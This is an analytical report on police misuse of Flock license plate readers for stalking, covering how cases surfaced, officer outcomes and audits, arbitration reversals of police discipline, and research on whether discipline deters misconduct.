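The Institute writes that most of its stalking cases surfaced after a victim complained and only a few began with an internal investigation. That may have been true when the list was short. The table below sorts the 90 entries by what first exposed the searches. A case counts under a heading only if the Institute, the Post or local coverage reports how the searches came to light. A phrase such as "an internal investigation concluded" doesn't qualify, because it doesn't identify what prompted the investigation.

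| What first exposed the searches | Cases |
|---|---|
| Audit or supervisor inside the agency | 12 |
| Complaint by a victim | 7 |
| Inquiry by a reporter | 5 |
| Victim's lookup on a public log website | 2 |
| Trigger not reported | 64 |

The table cannot rank these routes reliably because 64 triggers are unknown. It does suggest a change over time, since at least nine of the twelve internal discoveries came after Flock released its audit tool in April 2026. Before then, a victim or a journalist seems to have been more likely than a supervisor to expose an officer's misuse.

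Journalists often worked from the same logs that the departments had. Reporters at the Florida news outlet TCPalm noticed unusual patterns in audit data and exposed a Pinellas County deputy who had allegedly searched 300 times for a woman he wanted to date. A Post reporter spotted similar patterns in the data for Georgetown, Indiana. In a case not on the stalking list, USA Today found that an officer in Eastpointe, Michigan, had searched for one plate more than 600 times in ten months. Anyone could have found these repeated searches by sorting the logs by plate number.

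Victims have a harder time discovering misuse, especially when the suspect runs the department. After Michael Steffman, the police chief of Braselton, a small town near Atlanta, broke up with Marci Bakely in late 2023, he kept texting her about where she had been. She had a mechanic check her car for trackers three times. In July 2024 he admitted that he had looked her up on Flock and promised never to do it again. In fact, he searched for her plates and her teenage daughter's roughly 600 times over about 13 months, often between midnight and 4 a.m. Bakely learned this from HaveIBeenFlocked.com.

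Bakely asked for a restraining order in August 2025. The judge called Steffman's conduct "concerning" but refused because Bakely could not prove ongoing abuse, and suggested that she complain to the sheriff. The sheriff's office passed the case to state investigators, who arrested Steffman in November on charges of stalking, harassment and license plate reader misuse. He had resigned as chief shortly before, and he died in April 2026, before trial. The audit logs helped investigators once they had them, but Bakely had to start the investigation herself, and for more than a year nobody with access to the logs questioned Steffman's searches. Langley, Flock's chief executive, has cited a case that closely resembles this one as evidence that the safeguards work, because investigators used the logs.

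In Milwaukee, too, the public log website exposed an officer before his own department did. Josue Ayala searched for a woman he was dating and her former partner nearly 180 times over two months in 2025, and IBTimes UK reports that he logged the searches as "investigation". The two victims found the searches by looking up their own plates. Ayala resigned after prosecutors charged him and later received 12 months' probation. Prosecutors also charged the internal affairs detective who had helped investigate him. According to a criminal complaint, the detective admitted to putting a GPS tracker on a victim's car.

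The Milwaukee department responded by revoking most officers' access to Flock. Lufkin, Texas, disabled all its cameras after a grand jury indicted an officer who had allegedly run more than 10,000 searches for his ex-girlfriend and people she knew. Such measures remove the opportunity for misuse but also take the tool away from officers who had used it properly.

### What happened to the officers

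The entries on the Institute's stalking list only partly support its statement that nearly all the officers faced charges and lost their jobs. In the table, "charged" includes arrests, indictments and convictions.

| Job | Charged | Referred or under criminal investigation | No criminal case mentioned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fired | 16 | 3 | 7 | 26 |
| Resigned or retired | 6 | 1 | 14 | 21 |
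| Left, manner not stated | 8 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Suspended, demoted or on leave | 5 | 1 | 5 | 11 |
| Outcome not stated | 21 | 1 | 1 | 23 |
| Total | 56 | 6 | 28 | 90 |

Fifty-six officers lost or left their jobs and 56 faced charges, but only 30 entries record both. Eighty-two record at least one, so "nearly all" would be accurate only for officers who were charged or who lost or left their jobs. The real figures are somewhat higher because the entries are out of date. For example, the list still shows the Menasha officer on leave, although he resigned and a judge sent him to jail.

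Prosecutors charged 16 of the 26 fired officers, but only 6 of the 21 who resigned or retired. The officers who resigned may have committed less serious misconduct, or a resignation may settle the matter for the department, which then has less reason to call a prosecutor.

Punishments varied widely. A judge sentenced a former deputy in Riverside County, California, to six years in prison, though his ten convictions also covered stalking by other means. An officer in Orange City, Florida, who had tracked his girlfriend got five years' probation and a $618 fine. In Fort Bend County, Texas, a sheriff's lieutenant who had monitored several people dozens of times served a two-day suspension.

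In one of the earliest cases, in 2022, Victor Heiar, a police lieutenant in Kechi, Kansas, used Flock to follow his estranged wife. When she drove their children to her father's house for breakfast, he texted her demanding to know where she had taken them. He later described the restaurant where she had just celebrated her birthday and the day care center whose location she had hidden from him. Heiar pleaded guilty to computer crime and stalking and received 18 months' probation. His department fired him, and the state revoked his police certification.

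George Oppedyk, the sheriff of Jerome County, Idaho, faced no charges. A prosecutor filed a complaint about him with the state attorney general, and in the following weeks Oppedyk searched for his wife's car several times a day, according to the current sheriff, Gary Taylor. Oppedyk said he was checking the system's reliability. In February 2026 the attorney general wrote that his office could not prove a crime beyond a reasonable doubt. Misuse of a license plate reader is not in itself a crime in Idaho. Oppedyk left office in April, more than two years before his term ended. An elected sheriff has no chief who can suspend him or cut off his login, so without a criminal case the decision to leave was largely his own. Taylor asked the Post, "what's to deter other people from doing the same thing?"

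### What the audits of 2026 found

Flock's audit tool flags patterns such as repeated searches for one vehicle or searches by off-duty officers. It was optional at first, and about one agency in four had turned it on by August 2026. Some of those agencies found several offenders at once. In Georgia, the Albany department fired five officers after the tool flagged signs of misconduct, Savannah fired six employees, and DeKalb County police suspended eight after an audit. That is 19 people in three departments, compared with about 50 that the Post had counted nationwide over several years.

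Departments responded to such searches differently. Savannah fired all six and left the criminal investigation to the state, while a DeKalb spokesperson told Croft that the county had not fired or charged any of the eight. Savannah's mayor, Van Johnson, said that "the safeguards worked".

Atlanta, which has Georgia's largest police force, had announced no misconduct involving Flock license plate readers when the mayor ordered an audit. *Flock audit finds dozens of questionable searches by Atlanta police officers* (Abusaid, 2026) reports that the city checked 115,578 searches from 2026 and flagged about 79, or 0.07 percent. The police chief allowed 60 days to investigate the flagged searches, and the city stressed that they may turn out to be legitimate.

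The Atlanta percentage is a poor guide to how many officers abuse the system, because the 79 searches could belong to one officer or to 79. An officer who looked up an ex once, during a shift and with a plausible reason, would probably not stand out in an audit. Some officers are also wrongly suspected. ABC15's *Surprise officer cleared of misusing license plate readers* (2026) reports one such case in Arizona.

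Other audits found violations by the institution more than by individual operators. San Francisco police had searched the city's Flock cameras on behalf of federal and out-of-state agencies (Bradley, 2026, *SFPD audit shows Flock cameras accessed on behalf of federal, out-of-state agencies*). In Alexandria, Virginia, audit reports showed at least 56 apparent violations, mostly searches without a case number or an adequate explanation. Punishing one officer would do little about either problem, because both practices were routine.

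Thirteen states require departments to audit these searches, but a department that audits itself decides how thorough the audit is. In Utah, KSL surveyed more than 30 agencies and heard back from 23. Their audit schedules varied, and one police department said it audits weekly. The survey also uncovered what appears to be the state's first publicly known case of misuse, involving the detective with the closed case number. A state council had suspended his police certification for 18 months.

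Cases often cluster in one department. In September 2026, five Indianapolis officers stood accused of misuse, and the police chief said their conduct had "crossed into criminal" territory (Parks, 2026, *Five Indianapolis police officers accused of abusing Flock license plate readers*). Braselton lost its chief and fired a second officer. Misuse may spread where supervisors tolerate it. Coty Hall, whom the Niceville, Florida, department fired over 192 improper searches, told the Post that "pretty much everybody" there misused the system, though the chief said an audit had found only one offender. Clusters may also appear because an audit checks everyone at the same time, so a department that finally looks finds several offenders at once. The first explanation would strengthen the case for penalizing the institution, but the published cases are not enough to distinguish the two.

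### Whether earlier arrests deterred later offenders

Several officers kept searching while other officers' arrests were in the news. Investigators say an officer in Haines City, Florida, looked up his estranged wife's car more than 700 times between September 2024 and June 2026. During that period, Florida authorities arrested officers in Orange City, Niceville and Monroe County for similar searches. A deputy in Jackson County, Indiana, allegedly ran more than 2,000 searches for his ex-girlfriend from January through August 2026. In Conyers, Georgia, a police supervisor's alleged searches began in April 2026, five months after state investigators arrested the Braselton police chief.

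A severe penalty in a nearby town did not always deter misuse either. About a year after the Kechi case, the police chief of Sedgwick, another small town near Wichita, used Flock to track his ex-girlfriend and her new boyfriend more than 200 times, and he also lost his job.

Some offenders knew the risk and carried on. 404 Media, a technology news site, obtained a police affidavit about the Orange City officer. It describes how a colleague saw the ex-girlfriend's car on his screen and told him to stop because he could get in trouble. The officer replied that he knew that and was going to stop. A department might hope for this kind of informal control, but the warning went no further than a private conversation.

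These cases prove that publicity did not stop everyone, but they don't show how many people it did stop, because an officer who reads about an arrest and decides against a search never appears on the Institute's list or any other.

The rising number of known cases does not show whether misuse is rising, because it depends on both how many officers offend and how many get caught. For example, if 1,000 officers a year abuse the system and departments discover 2 percent of them, there are 20 known cases. If arrests then deterred half of the abusers while audits raised the discovery rate to 20 percent, there would be 100 known cases the next year, even though half as many officers abused the system.

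A department could separate the two effects by running the same audit on logs from before and after a well-publicized arrest and comparing the rates. Many cases from 2024 and 2025 surfaced in 2026, which shows that the old logs are available. Atlanta's audit covered only 2026 and gave a single total, so it cannot show a trend.

### How many abusers go uncaught

Flock and its supporters treat the arrests as proof that the system polices itself. David Ulevitch, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in Flock, called the 40-odd cases "an infinitesimally small number". He added that without Flock those officers would have escaped discipline. That is only partly true, because without Flock they could not have run the searches.

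The ACLU objects that the arrests cannot show how well the safeguards work, because without knowing how many officers misuse the system, nobody can tell whether the audits catch 95 percent of violators or 5 percent. The Post's 46 Flock cases are consistent with either rate. A 95 percent rate would mean about 48 abusers in all, or one user in 2,900, while a 5 percent rate would mean 920, or about one user in 150.

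The long-running cases suggest that, until recently, the true rate was nearer the low end. An officer in Katy, Texas, allegedly searched for his ex-partner more than 2,000 times in 11 months. If each search had even a 0.1 percent chance of drawing attention, he would have had only about a 14 percent chance of reaching 2,000 unnoticed. But this calculation treats each search as a separate risk, and detection probably depended on whether anybody read the log at all. The case is also extreme, and officers whom a supervisor stopped after two searches would rarely make the news.

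The 19 people whom three Georgia departments disciplined are better evidence, because those departments looked for misuse. Their cases imply that ordinary supervision had missed most of the misuse that an automated check could find. The ACLU wants an independent evaluator to measure how much the automated check misses. The evaluator could have officers run a known number of improper searches as a test, some crude and some with plausible reasons, and count how many the check flags.

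## What happens to police discipline on appeal

An officer fired after an audit finds misconduct may still get the job back on appeal. *Police Arbitration* (Rushin, 2021) describes a case from Seattle. In 2014 Officer Adley Shepherd punched a handcuffed woman who had kicked at him from the back seat of his patrol car, and fractured the bone around her eye. The police chief fired him in November 2016, and he appealed under his union contract. Two years later an arbitrator agreed that he had broken the rules on force but called firing too severe. She replaced it with a 15-day suspension and ordered the city to reinstate him with back pay. In 2019 a judge overturned her ruling, which courts very rarely do.

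### From the chief's decision to the arbitrator

Before firing an officer, a department usually has to hold a short hearing. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1985 that many public employees have a property right in their jobs, so the employer must first tell them the charges, explain the evidence and let them respond. After the chief decides, the officer can file a grievance, a formal complaint that the penalty violates the union contract. In an earlier study of 656 departments, Rushin found that the median department offers up to four levels of appeal. The last is normally binding arbitration.

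The union and the city usually choose the arbitrator together, by taking turns striking names from a list, typically of seven, until one remains. Unions strike arbitrators who usually side with chiefs, and cities strike those who usually side with officers, so an arbitrator who wants more cases has a reason to give each side something. A few arbitrators may decide most appeals. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Disciplinary Grievance Procedure for Chicago Police Department Members* (2021) found that three arbitrators handled 90 percent of the city's completed grievance arbitrations over about three years.

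The arbitrator decides whether the department had "just cause" for the penalty. Many use some version of seven questions that the arbitrator Carroll Daugherty set out in the 1960s:

1. Did the employer warn the employee of the likely consequences?
2. Was the rule reasonably related to the work?
3. Did the employer check whether the employee had broken the rule before imposing a penalty?
4. Was the investigation fair and objective?
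5. Did it produce substantial proof?
6. Has the employer applied its rules and penalties evenhandedly?
7. Does the penalty fit the offense and the employee's record?

In about 70 percent of the departments in Rushin's earlier study, the arbitrator hears the case afresh. The department has to prove the misconduct again and justify the penalty, and the arbitrator can lower the penalty but not raise it. A fired officer therefore has little to lose by appealing. Ordinary appeals courts, by contrast, mostly correct legal errors and accept the facts the trial court found. Federal appeals courts reversed only 6.6 percent of criminal appeals in the year to June 2018.

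### What courts can do about a ruling

A city that loses in arbitration can go to court, but judges generally do not ask whether the arbitrator made the best decision. In May 2026 the District of Columbia Court of Appeals let stand a 45-day suspension for an officer the city wanted to fire. He had shot and seriously injured an unarmed man while off duty in 2009, according to HRD's *Arbitrator overrules employer's termination call* (2026). Appeals courts in Illinois (Illinois State Bar Association, *Village of Hampshire v. Illinois Fraternal Order of Police Labor Council*, 2026) and Iowa have also recently upheld reinstatements.

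The main exception is a ruling that violates public policy. The New York Appellate Digest (2017) reports one such case, in which an employee of New York's prison system, not a police officer, had improperly used a confidential database 14 times and shared confidential information with a parolee at least once. The arbitrator dismissed the charges and gave her back a job with the same access. The court threw out the arbitrator's ruling, partly because she had received no penalty.

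An Illinois appeals court reached the opposite result in the case of an officer accused of secretly installing and monitoring cameras in his ex-wife's home. An arbitrator had reduced his firing to a one-year suspension, and the court found that this did not violate public policy, according to the Illinois State Bar Association. These are only two cases, from different states, but they suggest a court is more likely to overturn an arbitrator's decision that removes all punishment than one that substitutes a long suspension. Few cities could count on a judge to restore the firing of an officer who stalked someone with license plate readers.

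### How often arbitrators reduce discipline

Rushin's 2021 study covers 624 arbitration rulings issued between 2006 and 2020 in at least 28 states, Puerto Rico and the District of Columbia. He drew them from a commercial database and the public records of Minnesota's mediation bureau. Arbitrators reduced or overturned the discipline in 52 percent of cases. They ordered departments to rehire the officer in 46 percent of the 333 firing cases, and they shortened suspensions by about 49 percent on average.

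Other counts of how often discipline is reduced or overturned range from 24 to 85 percent. In 2017 the Washington Post reporters Kimbriell Kelly, Wesley Lowery and Steven Rich found that 37 large departments had fired 1,881 officers since 2006 and had to reinstate 451 of them, or 24 percent, after appeals. Chicago's inspector general examined 370 grievances that ended between November 2014 and December 2017, and found that 78 percent had led to less discipline or none. Philadelphia's police oversight commission reported in 2025 that arbitrators had reinstated 85 percent of the fired officers whose cases they decided between 2022 and early 2024, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Despite reforms, 85% of fired Philly cops are reinstated through arbitration*.

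| Source of the count | Cases included | Outcome | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Post | 1,881 fired officers, whether or not they appealed | Reinstated | 24% |
| Rushin | 333 firings that an arbitrator decided | Reinstated | 46% |
| Rushin | 624 penalties of all kinds that an arbitrator decided | Reduced or overturned | 52% |
| Chicago Office of Inspector General | 370 grievances over penalties short of firing, including settlements | Reduced or removed | 78% |
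| Philadelphia oversight commission | 20 firings that an arbitrator decided | Reinstated | 85% |

Much of the difference comes from which cases each study counted. The Post counted every officer the departments fired, while Rushin counted only firings that reached a ruling. Officers with hopeless cases may never appeal, and others settle first. Both results can be right. If about half of all fired officers reached an arbitrator and 46 percent of those won, about 24 percent of all fired officers would return. This is only a rough check, because the two studies cover different departments and the Post's count may include settlements.

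The Chicago rate also falls when cases without a grievance are counted. The 370 grievances made up about 52 percent of the sustained cases in which officers had a right to file one, and about 39 percent of all sustained cases. Officers therefore got their discipline reduced in roughly 41 percent of eligible cases and 30 percent of all sustained cases. These figures still aren't comparable with the Post's, because the inspector general left out firings, which Chicago sends to a separate police board.

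The Philadelphia rate is based on 20 published cases, 17 of which ended in reinstatement. If two of those 17 had gone the other way, the rate would be 75 percent. Thirteen of the 17 reinstated officers received a lesser penalty, and four received none. An earlier Inquirer investigation of 170 Philadelphia decisions and settlements, which covered all kinds of discipline, found that the union succeeded about 70 percent of the time.

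Reinstatement rates also differ between cities. In the Post's count, San Antonio had to take back 31 of 44 fired officers, Denver 21 of 31 and Philadelphia 44 of 71. The other 34 departments combined had to take back about 20 percent. A national average is therefore of little use for estimating the risk that a particular officer faces.

The relevant figure for deterrence is the share of all firings that stand, because an officer deciding whether to misuse a tool does not yet know whether an appeal will follow. The Post's 24 percent is therefore the right reversal rate for the earlier example, where it gives an expected penalty of $5,700. San Antonio's reversal rate would lower that to about $2,200. Both figures are slightly too low because they leave out the suspensions that many reinstated officers still serve.

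### The reasons arbitrators give

The most common reason arbitrators reduce discipline is that they find the penalty disproportionate. In an Ohio case that Rushin describes, a police officer sent sexual messages to crime victims while on duty, skipped a disciplinary interview and worked a second job at a liquor store without permission. The arbitrator found a "mountain of misconduct" but ordered the department to rehire him, citing his marital problems and his acceptance of responsibility.

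Some penalties look excessive only when compared with what the same department gave other officers. In Youngstown, Ohio, an arbitrator cut a 15-day suspension to half a day because an earlier officer had received a lighter penalty for something similar. This could matter a great deal in license plate cases, because a department that suspended its first offender for two days will find it harder to fire the second, even if the chief now considers the offense more serious.

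Less often, the arbitrator did not think the department had proved the misconduct. One department traced an email that broke its rules to an officer's home internet connection, but the arbitrator did not think this proved she had sent it. A log entry under an officer's name has the same weakness if colleagues share logins, as prosecutors say happened in Indianapolis.

Procedural errors were the main reason in only 42 of the 327 cases in which arbitrators reduced or overturned discipline. Some departments had taken too long to investigate, and others had given the officer too little notice. An Iowa officer's reinstatement, which a court upheld in December 2025, depended on the notice that the union contract required before a firing, according to HRD's *Iowa court upholds Colfax officer reinstatement, warns HR on CBAs*.

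An arbitrator can also overturn a firing because the department had no rule covering the conduct. Youngstown fired a police lieutenant accused of failing to investigate more than a dozen cases of child sexual abuse or child pornography. WFMJ's *Arbitrator rules in favor of former Youngstown police officer* reports that the arbitrator found the firing unjustified because the department had no written policy or agreement on investigating tips sent by email. A department that gives its officers an AI tool before writing rules for it could lose a case for the same reason, even if the misconduct was serious.

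### Whether arbitrators are too lenient

Critics argue that the method of choosing arbitrators rewards compromise. The political scientist Mark Iris found that arbitrators in Houston removed 419 of the 899 suspension days they reviewed between 1994 and 1998, and his study of Chicago found a similar pattern. Rushin's figures are also close to half, which fits this theory. Compromise does more harm in policing than in a business dispute because it can return a dangerous officer to the street. In San Antonio, a man under arrest accused an officer of offering to fight him for his release, and the department fired the officer. An arbitrator reinstated the officer, whose patrol car camera later recorded him making a similar offer to someone else. The department fired him again, and an arbitrator reinstated him again.

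But a success rate of about half would also be normal if arbitrators decided each case on its merits. Departments and unions tend to settle the cases with an obvious winner, so the ones that reach a ruling are close. Rushin accepts that his data cannot separate the two explanations. Police officers are also not unusual among unionized workers, since figures from Minnesota show unions winning at about the same rate outside policing.

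Unions say that many of the firings should be overturned. Police1's *Arbitrator reinstates Ohio officer who accused city of retaliation* (2026) describes an officer in Rocky River who brought a vote of no confidence against his chief and alleged that the city fired him two years later in retaliation. Without an outside reviewer, an officer in that position would have to rely on the managers he accuses. The same is true of an officer who reports a supervisor for misusing a camera system.

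Departments also lose because they prepare badly. Tyler Adams found that arbitrators overturned nearly 47 percent of the police firings in the 92 arbitrations he studied, often citing inadequate investigations or weak proof. He puts most of the blame on the departments. In Philadelphia, a police union leader said that the union's lawyers facing the city's were like a professional basketball team playing a grade school team. A city that wants its firings to stand could start by spending more on investigators and lawyers, which requires no change in the law.

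Some states no longer let the two sides choose the arbitrator in police discipline cases. Minnesota has assigned arbitrators from a rotating panel since 2020, and a 2021 Washington State law assigns them from a roster in alphabetical order, according to a summary from the Washington State Legislature. These changes offer a way to test the critics' theory that arbitrators compromise to win more work. If the theory is right, arbitrators should uphold more discipline once the parties can no longer choose them, although the share upheld could also change if unions and cities settle different cases.

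Oregon went further by requiring departments to have a schedule of penalties for each type of misconduct and barring arbitrators who agree that the misconduct happened from changing a penalty that fits the schedule. Because arbitrators most often object to the penalty, this rule should prevent more firings from being overturned than a new way of choosing arbitrators would. It would also let a department set the penalty for an improper license plate search in advance.

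### Whether audit logs make discipline harder to overturn

Recorded evidence helps investigators. In *Body-Worn Cameras and Adjudication of Citizen Complaints of Police Misconduct*, Çubukçu, Sahin, Tekin and colleagues (2021) studied Chicago's police districts, which received body cameras at different times. After the cameras arrived, investigators closed fewer complaints for lack of evidence and sustained more of them. The study did not measure whether the penalties survived an appeal.

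Video can help either side in an appeal. In September 2025 an arbitrator upheld the firing of a Louisville officer for excessive force and for lying about it, after footage from a colleague's body camera and from the building's owner contradicted the officer's account, according to Bloomberg Law (2025). In April 2026 an arbitrator cleared a campus police sergeant in Massachusetts after reviewing video and expert analysis, according to his union, NEPBA (2026).

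An audit log proves less than a video because it records the search but not the reason for it. The reason can still be disputed, as in a case from San José, California. According to the arbitration record the city published, an officer chatted with a mother at a school event in 2022 and ran her license plate through a state police database two minutes after he had finished with the event. Three days later he stopped his car outside her home and tried to talk to her. Prosecutors declined to charge him, and the city fired him in July 2023.

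The log showed that the officer had run the woman's plate, and nobody at the 2024 arbitration disputed it. That left two harder questions, his motive and whether firing him was fair. The city argued that he ran the plate to pursue her, citing his remark to investigators that "curiosity killed the cat". He said that her registration sticker had looked out of date. His union argued that officers run plates all day and that he already knew roughly where she lived. It also listed officers who had kept their jobs, including a lieutenant who had repeatedly looked up drivers' records and contacted a female city employee but was only demoted, and an officer who got a 40-hour suspension for unauthorized searches and false statements to investigators.

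The charges a department chooses can also affect whether a firing survives appeal. San José's chief considered some of the officer's answers dishonest but did not charge him with dishonesty. The arbitrator noted that a sustained finding of dishonesty almost always ends a police officer's employment. Officers who enter a false reason for a search, as those in Menasha and Shively did, leave a written record of the lie. Charging that lie separately could make the firing easier to defend, though the department might then have to meet a higher standard of proof. But Rushin found 56 officers who won their jobs back despite accusations of significant dishonesty.

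A long series of searches is much stronger evidence than one, because an officer can explain a single search of an ex-girlfriend's plate but hardly 2,000 of them. The number also makes firing look more proportionate. But the department may have to explain why nobody stopped the searches earlier, and an officer could argue that a rule the department never enforced was not really a rule. If the evidence supported the fired Niceville officer's claim that misuse there was widespread, an arbitrator would take it seriously.

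A department can answer that claim by auditing every user and punishing similar offenses alike. It can also prove that it warned people. In a case before the Commonwealth Court of Pennsylvania (2021), an audit found that an employee had used a state criminal justice database to search for herself, her relatives, police officers and government officials. She admitted the searches but told the arbitrator that they had legitimate business purposes. She could not easily claim that nobody had told her the rule, because the database's login screen warned users that misuse could lead to prosecution.

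Logs should therefore help departments most when an officer argues that proof is lacking, but lack of proof accounts for only a minority of reversals. Logs also help show that a punishment is proportionate when the officer made many searches, and that officers are treated equally when the department has audited everyone. They would help less in cases of careless use, because a log may not record whether the officer made the required check. The officer would also have a strong defense if colleagues skipped the same check without penalty.

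### Rulings so far on misuse of searches

No appeal or arbitration ruling on misuse of a license plate reader or any other AI tool appears to be public yet. Some may exist, since many arbitration rulings are confidential. Other cases may still be pending, because arbitration often takes eight months to two years after a firing, and many of the firings for such misuse happened in the summer of 2026.

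The closest precedent involves an older police database. In Toledo, Ohio, the department fired a patrolman who reportedly ran the plate of a car parked outside his ex-wife's home. An arbitrator ruled that the department lacked just cause, awarded him back pay and imposed a 20-day unpaid suspension, partly for leaving his assigned area, according to the Toledo Blade's *Ex patrolman ordered reinstated* (2014). Police1's *Ohio officer fired for uploading unauthorized BWC videos to YouTube* (2025) reports that an officer in Columbus, Ohio, who was fired in March 2025 for improperly downloading and sharing body camera footage, won his job back that November with full back pay.

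Neither case involved hundreds of searches, and arbitrators may judge recent cases more harshly. *Calif. officer fired for giving ALPR location data to domestic violence suspect* (Putman, 2026) describes a San José firing that could be one of them. The officer used his own phone to find a car on the Flock system and sent the location to his cousin, the suspect, who then tracked down his accuser. An arbitrator in such a case could weigh a harm that was missing in Toledo.

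### Resigning before a finding

An officer who resigns during an investigation usually has no discipline to appeal. Of the 90 officers on the Institute for Justice's stalking list, 21 had resigned or retired, so their cases will probably never reach arbitration. Resigning lets the officer avoid being fired, and it lets the chief avoid an appeal that the city might lose and then owe back pay. Chiefs have more reason to accept resignations in cities where arbitrators reinstate officers more often. Reinstatement rates therefore understate the effect of arbitration, since they leave out officers whom a chief allowed to resign because a firing might be overturned.

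Closing an investigation when an officer resigns can harm later employers and the public, because the file then contains an allegation but no sustained finding. A new employer sees a resignation, and if the officer misuses a tool again, the next arbitrator may treat it as a first offense. Laws that open police records to the public can miss these cases too. California opened records of police dishonesty only where an agency had sustained a finding, and lawmakers later extended the rule to officers who resigned before the investigation ended.

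Settlements can have a similar effect on officers who stay. The Chicago Office of Inspector General found that settlements regularly removed rule violations from officers' records after investigators had sustained them. As a result, a supervisor who later looks for a pattern of misuse may not find one.

A department can avoid part of this problem by finishing the investigation after the officer leaves and sending the result to the state body that certifies police officers. This is easier for database misuse than for most misconduct, because the log remains and investigators can count the searches without the officer's cooperation. They may still need the officer to explain why the searches were made, and a former employee has little reason to answer questions.

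## Whether discipline that stands changes behavior

A penalty that survives appeal can reduce misconduct in three ways. It can deter the punished officer from offending again (specific deterrence) and deter colleagues who hear about it (general deterrence). A firing or a transfer to desk work also removes the officer's opportunity to offend (incapacitation). A penalty can have one effect without the others. A two-day suspension may deter misconduct but removes the opportunity only briefly, and a firing that a department keeps quiet does not warn colleagues.

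Most of the evidence comes from Chicago, where a public database holds nearly 250,000 complaints against police officers since 1988. These studies mostly measure misconduct by counting complaints, which misses unreported misconduct. *Going the Extra Mile* (Ba, 2020) found that where complaining takes more effort, residents complete fewer complaints and officers use force more often. A department could therefore record fewer complaints while its officers behaved worse.

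### The punished officer

*Does Discipline Decrease Police Misconduct?* (Rozema and Schanzenbach, 2023) reports strong evidence that Chicago officers commit less misconduct after investigators sustain a complaint against them.

The effect of discipline is hard to isolate because an officer's complaints often fall without it. Schanzenbach showed in his earlier essay that Chicago officers with three to five years of experience draw more than twice as many complaints as officers with ten to twelve years. An officer with a sustained complaint may also have just had an unusually bad year, and would probably draw fewer complaints the next year anyway. A simple before-and-after comparison would count both declines as effects of discipline.

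Complaints can also fall without any improvement in conduct, if officers are moved to desk duty, where they meet few civilians, or stop making arrests. Rozema and Schanzenbach tested for both and found evidence of neither. They concluded that the officers behaved better, partly because of the oversight and partly because they worried about promotion, salary and desirable assignments.

The officers were probably not worried about the formal penalties. Ba et al. examined more than 25,000 allegations from three of the five largest US departments and found that departments almost never impose serious discipline, even after verifying a complaint. Chicago sets salaries by rank and years of service, and promotes mainly on exam scores. It looks at disciplinary history only for candidates who score high enough, and it ignores complaints that investigators did not sustain. A sustained complaint can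 therefore keep an ambitious officer from being promoted, even if a grievance later cancels the suspension. It matters much less to an officer who is close to retirement or doesn't want to be a sergeant.

An open investigation can also change behavior before any finding. Until 2021, Illinois law required a sworn statement from the person complaining before an investigation could proceed, and some of Chicago's supervising investigators obtained these statements more often than others. The city assigned complaints to these supervisors more or less at random, so similar officers could, by chance, face different odds of being investigated. Jordan and Kim (2025), in *Strengthening police oversight*, found that officers whose cases went to supervisors who opened more investigations drew fewer complaints during the first three months. Before a major scandal, these officers also made more arrests,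 so they weren't avoiding complaints by working less. After the scandal, the effect on arrests reversed.

By contrast, Mikdash (2023) found that internal affairs investigations in one large city changed neither arrests nor use of force. The results may differ partly because the Chicago studies found effects on a different outcome, complaints. The Chicago result also applies only to sustained complaints, and most investigations do not sustain the complaint.

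Even a strong effect on each punished officer would barely reduce complaints across a whole department at Chicago's rate of discipline. From 2010 to 2018 the city, with a force of more than 12,000, received about 2,900 on-duty complaints a year and sustained 3.1 percent of them, or about 90. Suppose those findings involved 90 officers who had each been drawing three times the average number of complaints, and the finding cut that in half. Complaints across the department would then fall by about 1 percent. If the effect lasted, the reduction would grow slowly as more officers were punished each year.

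### Colleagues who expect more scrutiny

Discipline could do far more if it also changed the behavior of officers who were not punished. The best evidence on this comes from events in which no one was punished. In 2014 an Illinois court ruled that the public could see police complaint records, and Chicago's police union wrote to warn its members (Ba, Rim and Rivera, 2024, *The Relationship between Officer Misconduct and Conviction-less Arrests*). The public barely noticed the ruling.

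Ba and Rivera (2019), in *The Effect of Police Oversight on Crime and Allegations of Misconduct*, found that serious complaints fell significantly after such warnings. In the final version, which appeared in 2026, these are complaints of constitutional violations. The public had hardly reacted, so the fall most likely reflects a change in officers' behavior rather than in residents' willingness to complain.

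To see whether crime rose as a result, Ba and Rivera used data from places without the same event to estimate what would have happened in Chicago without the warnings. They found no effect on crime or on how much work officers did. After a police shooting scandal in Chicago, by contrast, complaints and crime rose, while officers made fewer stops and used less force. Ba and Rivera attribute the rise in crime partly to civilians, who changed their behavior at the same time as the police. Researchers who relied on scandals in earlier studies may therefore have attributed effects of public anger to oversight.

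In June 2020, New York repealed 50-a, a state law that had kept police disciplinary records secret. Nahra (2025), in *This Is What Transparency Looks Like*, compared the trend in misconduct before and after and found that the repeal had not reduced it. The repeal coincided with the pandemic and the protests over George Floyd's murder, so the comparison is hard to interpret. But the result may also be real. The New York department has the final say on discipline and regularly reduces the penalties that a civilian board suggests, according to Schanzenbach, so officers may have learned that a public record rarely leads to anything worse. The Chicago officers, by contrast, got a direct warning from their own union, which they had reason to take seriously.

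Scrutiny also seems to have the most influence on officers with little misconduct on their records. Ba, Rim and Rivera looked at arrests that led to no conviction, which officers with many complaints make more often. These arrests fell after complaint records became public in Chicago, but the response was weaker among officers with a lot of misconduct on their records. General deterrence may work best on people who were not responsible for most of the misconduct.

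Discipline can also make officers avoid legitimate work. *Drive and Wave*, a study of the Los Angeles police after the Rampart corruption scandal, found that drug and prostitution arrests fell by almost half under tighter oversight before they rebounded. The proposed explanation is that suspects could complain about an arrest, while crime victims had less power to complain when an officer failed to make one.

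From 2017 onward, Chicago investigators sustained a much larger share of on-duty complaints, while total complaints, reported uses of force and police shootings all declined. Stoddard, Fitzpatrick and Ludwig (2024), in *Predicting Police Misconduct*, use these trends to argue that the city had become better at recording misconduct. The same trends would also appear if officers had noticed that complaints were more likely to be sustained and behaved better as a result. However, the city also introduced body cameras and overhauled its investigating agency in the same period, so it is unclear from the trends which change mattered.

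### Removing the worst officers

In 2014, Chicago police officer Jason Van Dyke shot and killed 17-year-old Laquan McDonald. Van Dyke had received more than 20 civilian complaints since 2000. In *Good Cop, Bad Cop*, Rozema and Schanzenbach (2019) used about 50,000 civilian complaints from 2002 to 2014 to test whether they predict serious misconduct. They adjusted each officer's record for the officer's assignment, then pulled unreliable figures toward the average so that one unlucky year would not make an officer look like a problem. They compared the adjusted records with the city's payouts in civil rights lawsuits.

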